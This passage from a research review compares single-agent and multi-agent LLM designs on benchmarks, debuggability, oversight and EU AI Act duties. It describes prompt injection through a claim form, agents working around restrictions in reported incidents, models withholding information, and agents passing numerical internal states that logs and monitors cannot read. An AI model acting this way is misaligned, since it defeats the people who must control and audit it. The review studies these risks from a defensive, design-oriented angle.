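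Across all comparisons with independent samples or a matched budget, the teams' accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Most of that gap comes from the comparisons with independent samples, where the teams trailed by 5.1 points. They trailed by only 1.2 points in the two studies that held some resource equal. One of those studies, by Tran and Kiela, matched the number of thinking tokens and found a gap of 0.7 points. The teams in that study led by 0.2 points when one "team" that was really a single agent revising its own work is excluded. The result on a matched budget is therefore closer to a tie than to a clear loss for teams.

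The nine studies are also not a fair sample of the field. Six were designed as sceptical tests of multi-agent claims, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. Without that study, the average gap shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.9. The audit is good evidence against a general advantage for teams, but it can't show how often a well-chosen team does better.

### When talk can add information

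PACE includes a proof about when a conversation can help. Let Y be the right answer, X_shared the evidence every agent has, and X₁ to X_K the evidence that only one agent each has. Suppose that

I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | X_shared) = 0

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that even if the agents pooled all their private evidence, it would add no information about the answer beyond what the shared evidence provides. Conversation then can't add any either, because the agents can build their messages only from evidence they already have and randomness, and processing evidence never adds information about the answer.

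If every agent in the Adelaide case has only the owner's claim form, and the form doesn't mention the builder, the agents can't discover the cut cable by debating. An agent that can read the electricity company's records can tell the others about it in a single message.

The condition concerns the pooled evidence because some facts are useful only in combination. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Knowing one or two of the numbers doesn't help, but knowing all three is enough to answer.

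The proof assumes a perfect reasoner, but real models overlook things in the evidence they have. Debate and resampling both give them another chance to notice, and only an experiment can show which is the better use of tokens.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting, using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies of the model debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the experiment rules out an advantage for debate of more than about 3.5 points. Debate also led the agents to agree on wrong answers. All five gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

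### Splitting the evidence on purpose

A second experiment used a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists designed to study human groups. All five agents received facts that favoured a wrong option, and each also received some of the facts that favoured the right one, so they had information to share.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Vote among 30 samples that each saw part of the evidence | 1.0% |
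| Debate among five agents with different parts | 18.2% |
| Guessing among the four options | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

With about the same number of tokens, debate did far better than voting, as the theory allows, but still worse than guessing. The agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. The single agent with all the evidence needed 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate.

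Newer models can do much better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test in which groups of four chose between two options. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

These tests are artificial because the experimenters could have given all the evidence to one agent, which is probably what a builder should do when possible. Splitting the evidence among agents makes more sense when it is too long for one context or when privacy rules prevent one agent from seeing all of it.

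### Why a good group can get worse

Discussion corrects some agents and misleads others. Suppose that in each round, a share a of the wrong agents become right and a share b of the right agents become wrong. If p is the share who are right now, the change in one round is

a(1 − p) − bp

A round of discussion lowers a group's accuracy when p, the share of agents who are right, is greater than a / (a + b). Here a is the share of wrong agents who get corrected, and b is the share of right agents who are persuaded of a wrong answer. If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. A group that is 60% right gains 12 points from corrections and loses 6 from bad persuasion, so it rises to 66%. A group that is 90% right gains 3 points and loses 9, so it falls to 84%. With more rounds at the same rates, both groups approach 75%.

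The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied had similar rates, but these measure changes in the majority view over a whole debate, not changes in individual agents' answers in one round. About a third of the wrong majorities became right and about a tenth of the right ones became wrong, which puts the threshold at 77%. Most initial majorities were wrong, so discussion helped overall, as expected.

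The formula assumes that a and b stay constant however many agents are right, but a lone correct agent is probably less likely to prevail than one whose answer three others share. The formula still explains why the same debate can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Under the formula, a verifier that allowed every helpful change of answer but only a fifth of the harmful ones would lower b to 2% and raise the threshold to 94%.

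### Five team structures on six benchmarks

The largest controlled comparison covers tasks in which agents use tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools stayed the same across the five structures:

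| Structure | How the agents work | Average success | Average turns | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents discuss the task over several rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator hands out subtasks and reviews the results | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
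| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Apart from the independent teams, the averages are almost the same, but the results for individual benchmarks differ more. The changes in the next table are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Change with an independent team | Change with a centralized team |
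|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts in web pages) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

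The traces show why the results were most extreme in PlanCraft and Finance Agent. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the item. In Finance Agent, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. Those jobs don't depend on each other, and the orchestrator could combine the results at the end.

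Token use was unequal, although Kim and colleagues set the same limit on total iterations and describe the token budgets as matched. Centralized teams had nearly the same success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per token, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. This makes the teams' losses more convincing, because they lost despite using more tokens. The extra tokens may also explain part of the gain in financial analysis.

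### How firm is the 45% threshold?

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 results to predict when a team would help. Adding agents changed the predicted score in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's success rate on a standardized scale. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, additional agents lower the predicted score.

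The direction makes sense, because an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves less room for improvement, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The 45% figure is much less certain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The 0.236 also stopped being statistically significant when Kim and colleagues accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The effect of P by itself remained significant, but it only shows that all the structures do better on tasks where a single agent does well, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to add agents.

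As a rule of thumb, the threshold did better. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings (94%) of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. But there are exceptions in both directions. Decentralized teams improved on the single agent by 5.6% on WorkBench, where the single agent averaged 62.9%, and centralized teams did much worse than the single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent averaged 34.4%. In the published version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

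The full regression has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler version that used only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full regression picked the best of the five structures in 87% of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it. It predicted success rates poorly for a benchmark left out of the fitting.

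It makes sense for a builder to measure a single agent first. If that agent fails often, a team is worth trying, but only if the task divides into independent parts.

### Did errors really multiply 17 times?

The amplification figure of 17.2 for independent teams in the first table is an estimate, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It is not a ratio of failure rates. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams failed only 1.2 times as often.

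Amplification by itself also did not predict success in the regression (p = 0.658). It did interact with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022), and higher amplification hurt more on tasks that a single agent handled well. This result held under the stricter test that the threshold failed. However, each team structure has just one amplification figure, applied to every benchmark, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of the structures' other differences.

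The centralized team had both central checking and an orchestrator that divided the work, so the drop in errors from 17.2 to 4.4 may not be due to checking alone. The independent team was also a weak baseline, because its aggregator combined the answers without comparing them or taking a vote. This may be why independent agents did so badly here, while independent samples with a vote did well in PACE.

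### Where teams have won

The clearest evidence for teams comes from tasks in which a single agent often fails to finish or looks in too few places.

*ST-Bench* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 data-analysis tasks from published Earth science research, such as training three models to predict river flow and comparing them. It tests five methods that automatically design a multi-agent workflow, each trained in two ways, with GPT-5 running every agent. Nine of the ten resulting workflows beat the cheapest single GPT-5 agent on 492 new queries, and the best scored nearly three times as high.

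The score for a task is the share of queries with a usable numerical result, multiplied by the average share of scientific targets those results met. Suppose a single agent returns usable numbers for 30% of queries and a workflow does so for 90%, and the usable results from each meet 60% of the targets on average. The single agent scores 0.18 and the workflow 0.54, although the workflow's usable results are no better.

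The trained workflows produced usable results more often than the single agent, but those results were of about the same quality. This is still useful, since a scientist can't use an analysis that ends in an error. But the best workflow took about four times as long as the single agent and had been optimized on similar queries. A faster workflow achieved most of the gain in less than twice the single agent's time. Giving a single agent the same extra time and a simple program that sends back unusable results would help show whether the gain came from using a team. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a rule of that kind did about as well as a trained evaluator.

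Extra effort does not always explain why orchestrated systems score higher than single agents. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compares the two on questions about data. When a single GPT-5.5 agent had to make as many calls as the orchestrated system, or had to use a tool before answering, it closed only 7–37% of the gap. Across 35 model-benchmark pairs, orchestration helped most where the single agent did worst, often because it answered without investigating. Part of that pattern comes from how the gain is calculated, because an agent that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points, and an unlucky low score for the single agent makes the gain look larger.

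Sharing findings can also help during a search. In *AgentFugue* (2026), Hu, Qian and colleagues had two agents work on the same question in parallel. A smaller model summarized what each had found or ruled out, and either agent could ask for details. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 56.2% alone and 71.2% in this arrangement, but the comparison is unfair because the pair had twice the single agent's budget. Two other multi-agent designs with the same budget per agent scored 56.2% and 59.0%, which suggests that the way the agents shared their findings made the difference. This fits the theory, because agents that search different pages have different evidence.

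Anthropic compared two ways of using agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Independent Claude Mythos Preview agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. A swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 with 27 million tokens, about three times as many per token. However, the swarm could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from the freedom to choose where to look, which a single agent could also be given.

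### Can one agent play every role?

If all the agents in a workflow run on the same model, one agent can take their roles in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that this need not change the result. At each step, the software gives the model the instructions for the current role and the history that the workflow would have shown that role. The model gets the same input as a separate agent would, so it produces each possible output with the same probability. This holds at every step, and therefore for the whole run. The proof assumes that tools always respond to the same input in the same way, that the next role depends only on the visible history, and that both versions use the same random choices, if any.

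The single agent can also use less compute because it can reuse its KV cache, which stores intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed. Suppose each of five steps adds 1,000 tokens, and every role needs the full history. Five separate agents without a shared cache process 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens, or 15,000 in total. One agent that keeps its cache processes 5,000.

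One agent did about as well as the separate agents and cost less in tests on coding, mathematics, question answering and travel planning, mainly with the older GPT-4o-mini. The tested version differed from the proof by keeping the whole conversation and adding each role's instructions at the end, so a reviewer could see everything the writer had been told. That could help, because no information is lost between roles, or it could make the reviewer less independent.

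This experiment isolates the effect of the number of agents better than most because the workflow's steps stayed the same, but it gives no reason to abandon fixed steps. It suggests that a team of agents on one model needs some other justification, such as working in parallel, keeping information separate or giving agents different permissions. The argument doesn't cover teams that use several models, which can't share a cache and may make different mistakes.

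### Fixed steps against free ones

*AgentOrch* (2026) is the most direct test of fixed steps. In one condition, a model wrote a complete workflow before it received the details of a case, and software then ran the workflow without calling the model again. In the other, the model chose each action after receiving the previous result. Both conditions used the same written procedures, tools and scoring.

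For every model, choosing step by step was more accurate than writing the workflow in advance. The gap narrowed to about 8 percentage points in the latest generation, so newer models are better at anticipating what a case will need. Training five models to write workflows raised their accuracy by another 12 points on average. *DynaFlow* (2026) contains a similar result for Qwen3.5-27B, which benefited from designing workflows for other agents only after it was trained to do so.

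This agrees with the insurance experiment by Dennis and colleagues, in which the model did better with the whole flowchart than with instructions for one step at a time. Neither result shows that letting a model choose its own steps is always better. The step-by-step agent in *AgentOrch* could call the model throughout the run, so it also had more chances to reason. The fixed workflow came from a model that had to plan for cases it hadn't seen, and an expert who has handled thousands of claims might write a better one. When the right steps are known exactly, as in MAKER's puzzle, a model gains nothing from choosing them.

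Restricting an agent's tools is another way to limit its freedom. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave the same models three ways to operate business software. One agent had ready-made tools, another used a web browser, and a third wrote its own commands in a terminal. The table gives the success rate over 729 tasks, with the average cost per task in brackets.

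| Model | Ready-made tools | Web browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

One task was to order an iPad. The agent with ready-made tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. The terminal agent made several mistakes in its commands, but it read the error messages and eventually placed the order.

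The ready-made tools failed mainly because they didn't cover the tasks. On the IT platform ServiceNow, agents with 83 narrow tools completed only 11.5–18.5% of tasks. On the business platform ERPNext, agents with seven general tools completed about 56–69%. Bechard and colleagues used the tool sets as they found them, so a company that built tools for its own tasks should get better results. They also scored only whether the agent completed the task, not whether it did anything it shouldn't, such as placing a wrong order through a terminal that allows any order.

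A narrower restriction may reduce task success much less. Concordat, which withheld only the tools that change a booking, had no statistically significant effect on task success.

### What a check adds

To measure what a verifier contributes, an experiment should run the same agent on the same task with and without it. Many comparisons instead give a verifier to the team but not to the single agent. One apparent gain in the PACE audit, 96.5% against 57.0%, came from a comparison whose two sides had different access to outside tools. PACE therefore requires that if one side gets a verifier, the other must get it too.

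The experiments closest to this standard used a single agent. XFlow's checks mainly improved rule-following, and the gain Voboril and Szeider found from testing came partly from having several attempts to choose from. A check can therefore help an agent solve more tasks if it gets another try. Otherwise, the check mostly turns a wrong result into no result, which is safer but leaves the task unsolved.

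### Do better models need teams less?

Better models should need less help on any given task, but they may also become better team members. The evidence points both ways.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer when the agents worked as equals. If that pattern holds, a team built to compensate for an older model's weaknesses may limit a newer model. But people also give better models harder work. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* was 42%, again below the supposed threshold.

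Working together is also a separate skill. In the tests behind Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two coding agents did worse together than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a game in which agents lost nothing by helping others and all had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing from it. For models that tried to cooperate but did it badly, an explicit protocol roughly doubled the result, which supports the use of constrained messages.

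Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game and found that coordination improved between model generations. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, made conflicting changes and abandoned much of their work. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of their changes successfully, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined their work reliably. All the games were bad, so better coordination did not yet lead to a better product.

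Few tests have compared one agent with many using the models of late 2026. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) ran one with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*. The agents planned investments in power plants, storage and networks for ten scenarios, including New York in 2035 and Brazil in 2030. Either a single agent or a team with ten specialized roles proposed limits on what to build. Ordinary software then calculated the cheapest investments within those limits, simulated a year of operation, and rejected any plan that broke a physical constraint or exceeded the carbon budget. The agent or team used the results to revise its proposals, and the software kept the cheapest accepted plan.

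All 40 runs produced an acceptable plan. Within each scenario, the most expensive of the four plans cost at most 0.3% more than the cheapest. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent's plan was cheaper than the team's in seven scenarios and cost the same in three. With Claude Opus 5.5, the team's plan was cheaper in three scenarios, the single agent's was cheaper in two, and the two plans cost the same in five.

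The teams thus gained no consistent advantage from their ten roles, although the budgets were not matched and each combination ran only once. The experiment may also have left little room for either approach to improve the results, since both had the same checks, the software did the optimization, and every search started from a default that allowed all available technologies. A problem hard enough that some runs fail would better test whether these models still benefit from a team.

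## Which design is easier to inspect, correct and hold to account?

People can control an agent system by ruling out behaviour before a run, stopping the system during the run, and finding out afterwards what went wrong so that they can fix it. The constrained design has a clear advantage before a run and a smaller one during it. Its advantage afterwards is much more doubtful, although its supporters often assume it.

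### Before and during a run

Both designs can guarantee whatever ordinary code enforces, such as an AUD 500 payment limit. A constrained system has more of this code, so it can also guarantee that payment never comes before the coverage check and, with a suitable protocol, that no agent waits forever for a message.

For everything else, a builder has only test results. An agent that breaks a rule in a fraction q of runs has a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ of passing n independent tests without a violation. To be 95% confident that q is below 1 in 1,000, the builder needs about 3,000 tests without a violation, and the result holds only for similar claims and the same model. The models inside a constrained system need such tests too, since code can't guarantee that the coverage agent reads a clause correctly. But the builder can test that step alone on stored cases, whereas testing an agent that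 chooses its own steps usually means running the whole task. Correcting a system with a new rule in code also has more predictable effects than correcting it with a new instruction or more training.

The harness executes every tool call, so it can easily halt a run by refusing the next one. It is harder to know what the system has left unfinished. A workflow that stops before payment leaves a completed form and a coverage decision, while an agent that chose its own steps may have promised the customer a payment and started two sub-agents that are still working. A stop also has to cut off the agent's access rather than only instruct it to stop, because the models in the incidents Anthropic reported in October 2026 mostly worked around restrictions.

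### Which step caused the failure?

Failure attribution is the task of finding which agent and which step caused a run to fail. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The decisive error is often not the first mistake. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every mistake in 50 failed runs and found nearly eight per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes that were not decisive.

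*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage method. First, a model marks suspicious steps, draws a graph of which steps depended on which, and picks a suspect step. The method then follows the graph backwards and forwards from that step and estimates, without rerunning the system, how the final answer would have changed if each step had been correct.

In one example, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a program. A web agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, the orchestrator passed them on, and an assistant made up an answer from them. The method identified the assistant's step as the decisive error because correcting it would have helped most.

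Wang and colleagues used Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs with human labels. The 126 short runs average about 9 steps and the 58 long ones about 52. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models on part of the same benchmark, using only a prompt.

| Method | Right step, short runs | Right step, long runs |
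|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, average of six older models | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| DCFA, average of the same six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| Prompt only, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Prompt only, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

Newer models with a simple prompt did better than the more elaborate method with older models, but the comparison is rough because the test sets differ. The long-run scores that Zheng and colleagues report are all multiples of 1/28, so one run can change a score by 3.6 points. DCFA also had the correct final answer to work from, which an investigator may not have. Finding the right agent is easier than finding the right step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of long runs but missed the step in almost two thirds of them.

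Models may have more information about which step failed than their answers reveal. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the failing step from a model's internal activity. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. However, the classifier had been trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, and the prompts included none.

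Which error counts as decisive also depends on the definition. Suppose the intake agent enters "storm" and an audit agent, whose job includes checking the cause, misses the error. By the definition above, the intake agent made the decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would instead choose the audit agent's step, because the run was recoverable until then. People need the first answer to improve the form and the second to improve the audit.

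### Are modular systems easier to debug?

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) argues that a standard workflow with one agent for each small group of tasks is convenient to debug, because decisions follow a predictable path. This is not an experimental result, but three sets of failure data provide a rough test.

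Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems and had a model search the full records for the decisive step. The model found it in 30.6% of failures from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and in 30.8% of those from Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and fixed roles. It found it in 29.6% of failures from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent. The coding agent had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modularity, but it provides no evidence that a team is easier to debug.

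*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that failures are much easier to locate in fixed workflows. Its method derives rules from tool descriptions, company policies and the run itself, then gives a model judge a list of the violations. It correctly identified the step at fault in 82.5% of failures of Flash, whose agents follow a troubleshooting guide for cloud services, compared with 42.7% for a single customer-service agent and 36.4% for Magentic-One.

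But the Flash runs had a median of only 3 steps, compared with 36 and 33 for the other two systems, so even a random guess would often be right. Each Flash step also contains about eight smaller ones, which an engineer would still have to search. The fixed workflow saved human annotators hardly any time. They spent an average of 22 minutes marking every failure in a Flash run, compared with 20 for a customer-service run and 24 for a Magentic-One run.

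The method that Qi and colleagues developed was tested on runs of very different lengths:

| Test set | Agents | Average steps | Right step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | Several | 9 | 48.4% |
| GAIA (research questions) | One | 29 | 38.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | One | 29 | 52.8% |
| Who&When, long runs | Several | 52 | 22.4% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | One | 52 | 26.0% |
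| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | One | 60 | 26.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | One | 120 | 24.4% |

The length of a run seems to matter more for debugging than the number of agents does. A fixed workflow may make debugging easier by keeping runs short, but dividing the same work among more agents does not shorten the run.

Better records help with either design. When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs from the records but kept the outputs, accuracy at identifying the decisive step fell from 30% to 19%. An output shows what an agent did, but without the input an investigator can't tell whether the agent ignored a fact or never received it. Letting the investigating model rerun the system from a suspected step raised accuracy by another 3 points.

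A rough diagnosis may be enough to correct an agent. Qi and colleagues gave an agent a diagnosis of each failure and had it try again, which raised its average success rate on three test sets from 78.1% to 88.9%. A diagnosis from a simple prompt raised it to 87.3%. They did not test a retry without a diagnosis, so some of each gain may come from the second attempt itself. On new tasks, where there was no earlier attempt to repeat, lessons from past failures still raised the success rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

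### How much damage can one agent do?

An agent that reads text from outsiders may mistake that text for instructions. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, for example by submitting a claim that contains an order to approve it immediately. If the agent that reads the claim can also make payments, one successful attack can move money. If it can only fill in a form, the worst result is a false form, which later checks may catch. Separating reading from payment also limits the damage from accidental errors.

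Splitting permissions equally among agents doesn't by itself reduce the expected loss from an attack. If one agent can spend AUD 70,000 and has a 1% chance of coming under an attacker's control, the expected loss is AUD 700. If seven agents can each spend AUD 10,000, each with the same 1% chance, the expected loss is still AUD 700, though the worst case is usually much smaller. If an attacker who controls one of the seven can take over the rest, the expected loss rises to about AUD 4,750. Splitting permissions therefore works best when the agents most exposed to outside text have the least power, and when control of one agent doesn't bring control of others.

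More agents also need more communication channels. Seven agents that can all message each other have 42 one-way channels, compared with 12 for a hub with six workers and 6 for a chain of seven. Wibowo and Polyzos (2025), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, argue that each added capability, such as a memory or a tool, is another place to attack. They recommend controlling who can write to an agent's memory and checking what the agent reads back, since one poisoned record can affect many later runs. They also recommend using ordinary algorithms for tasks that don't need a model, because fewer model calls leave fewer openings for attack. This favours constrained systems with plenty of code and few agents, rather than large teams with fixed roles.

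Permissions have to cover what agents can ask each other to do, as well as which tools they can use. An intake agent without a payment tool could still get the payment agent to pay. The payment function should therefore check for an approved claim, whichever agent makes the request.

An end-to-end system can follow the same principles if its harness sets the limits. For example, the orchestrator may start a sub-agent to read web pages, while the harness prevents that sub-agent from sending messages or spending money. If the orchestrator sets these permissions instead, an attacker who controls it can give every sub-agent all of the orchestrator's permissions.

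### Messages that people can't read

Schemas, logs and most monitors are designed for agents that communicate in text. Some recent systems instead pass internal numerical states from one model to another. One such state is the KV cache, which stores calculations that a single agent can reuse when it plays several roles. A second model that receives this cache can continue almost as if it had processed the text itself.

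Agents can pass internal states to each other directly instead of text. This avoids the slow step of writing and reading messages, and it can preserve information that text would omit. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of such methods, Liu (2026) notes that one token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, whereas an internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a team of agents in which only the last one writes text. The others reason by feeding their internal states back into themselves, then pass on their caches. LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than single agents and teams that use text. It also used 70.8–83.7% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast.

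Its agents share one model. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained network to translate between different models, making the exchange 2.5 times as fast as text and about 3.1–5.4% more accurate. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) compresses the translated cache and reports an exchange 8.5 times as fast as text in early experiments.

Higher accuracy does not prove that the agents communicated better. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that adding the sender's message raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 15 points. When they replaced that message with one about a different problem, 8.3 points of the gain remained. More than half of the benefit therefore did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the original problem.

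People can't read messages that are sent as arrays of numbers. A schema can still check that an array has the right size, but there is no "cause" field to compare with the electricity company's record. The defence that Xie and colleagues built wouldn't work either, because it splits messages into claims. A log could store the arrays, but an investigator couldn't read them, and the results from Chen and colleagues show how much accuracy falls even when only the inputs are missing.

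New tools recover part of what is lost. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a watermark for detecting changes to a cache sent between agents, though an unchanged cache can still contain a false belief. The tool in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) reads facts from a cache and flags any that conflict with what the sender has publicly committed to. It chooses from a small set of possible answers, so it suits questions chosen in advance.

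People can read text and code can check parts of it, but it is also an imperfect record because agents sometimes act against their stated reasoning. Liu recommends text where people or other organisations must oversee the exchange, and internal states for closely linked agents with compatible models, where speed matters and no user needs the message. A constrained system could follow this advice by allowing agents to exchange internal states within a stage and requiring a readable, checked result before the next stage.

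### Who answers for a mistake?

Some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carrier crews, do dangerous work with very few accidents. The organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe attribute this to habits such as studying near misses, distrusting simple explanations, and letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. Xian and colleagues include this kind of resilience among the principles agent systems could borrow.

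A near miss is an error that an agent repaired before it did harm. A designer who examines only failed runs misses these errors, and the next one might go unrepaired. Deferring to whichever agent knows most is harder to build into a fixed hierarchy. If the coverage agent comes across the owner's remark about the builder, it needs a way to stop the claim, even though its job is only to read the policy. The designer of a constrained system has to provide one. An end-to-end orchestrator can change its plan at once, but it may also ignore the warning.

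The comparison with human organisations has limits. Xian and colleagues point out that an agent's incentives come from a reward function rather than an employment contract. An agent also can't lose a licence or compensate a customer, so a person or company has to answer for the agent's actions.

Finding the agent that made the decisive error doesn't settle who is responsible. In the Adelaide claim, the intake agent entered "storm" on a form that had no option for a cut cable, and an employee may have approved the payment based on a summary that repeated the mistake. The person who designed the form may bear more responsibility than anyone who handled the claim. Wang and colleagues warn against relying on automatic attribution to assign responsibility without human oversight, and its error rates alone would justify that warning.

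Assigning responsibility before the run is safer. In a constrained system, each decision, form and permission can have a named owner because the designers know them in advance. An end-to-end system makes decisions that nobody listed, so its owner has to answer for the goal, tools and limits as a whole, which is a heavier but sometimes clearer responsibility. Responsibility may be hardest to assign in a modular system with agents from several companies, because each company can say that its own part worked as specified.

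### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not household claims like the one in Adelaide. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover.

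The Act does not require either design. The table sets out its main duties on logging and human oversight, with what each design would probably have to add:

| Duty | Constrained system | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Record relevant events automatically, so that people can trace how the system worked (Article 12) | The full input to each model call, and the outputs that checks rejected | The same, plus every tool call, new sub-agent and compression of the context |
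| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Access to the logs of every agent, including those from other companies | Storage that links each sub-agent's log to the run that started it |
| Let people understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it (Article 14) | The evidence behind each summary that a person has to approve | Tests that show where the agent fails, and approval before actions with serious consequences |
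| Let people interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state (Article 14) | A safe way to leave each step unfinished | A stop that reaches every sub-agent, and a list of the actions already taken |

A constrained system starts closer to compliance because its steps provide natural places for logs and approvals, but an approval can still be a formality. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An employee who sees only an audit agent's summary, and has two minutes to read it, has little chance of noticing that the recorded cause is wrong.

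With either design, compliance would be harder if agents exchanged internal states. The Act doesn't mention such messages, and a company could store them. But if agents share the reasons for a decision only as unreadable arrays, the company may struggle to show that people can trace the system's operation and interpret its output.

Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the outside suppliers of its models, tools and other components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

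## What does each design cost to run, and when is it worth it?

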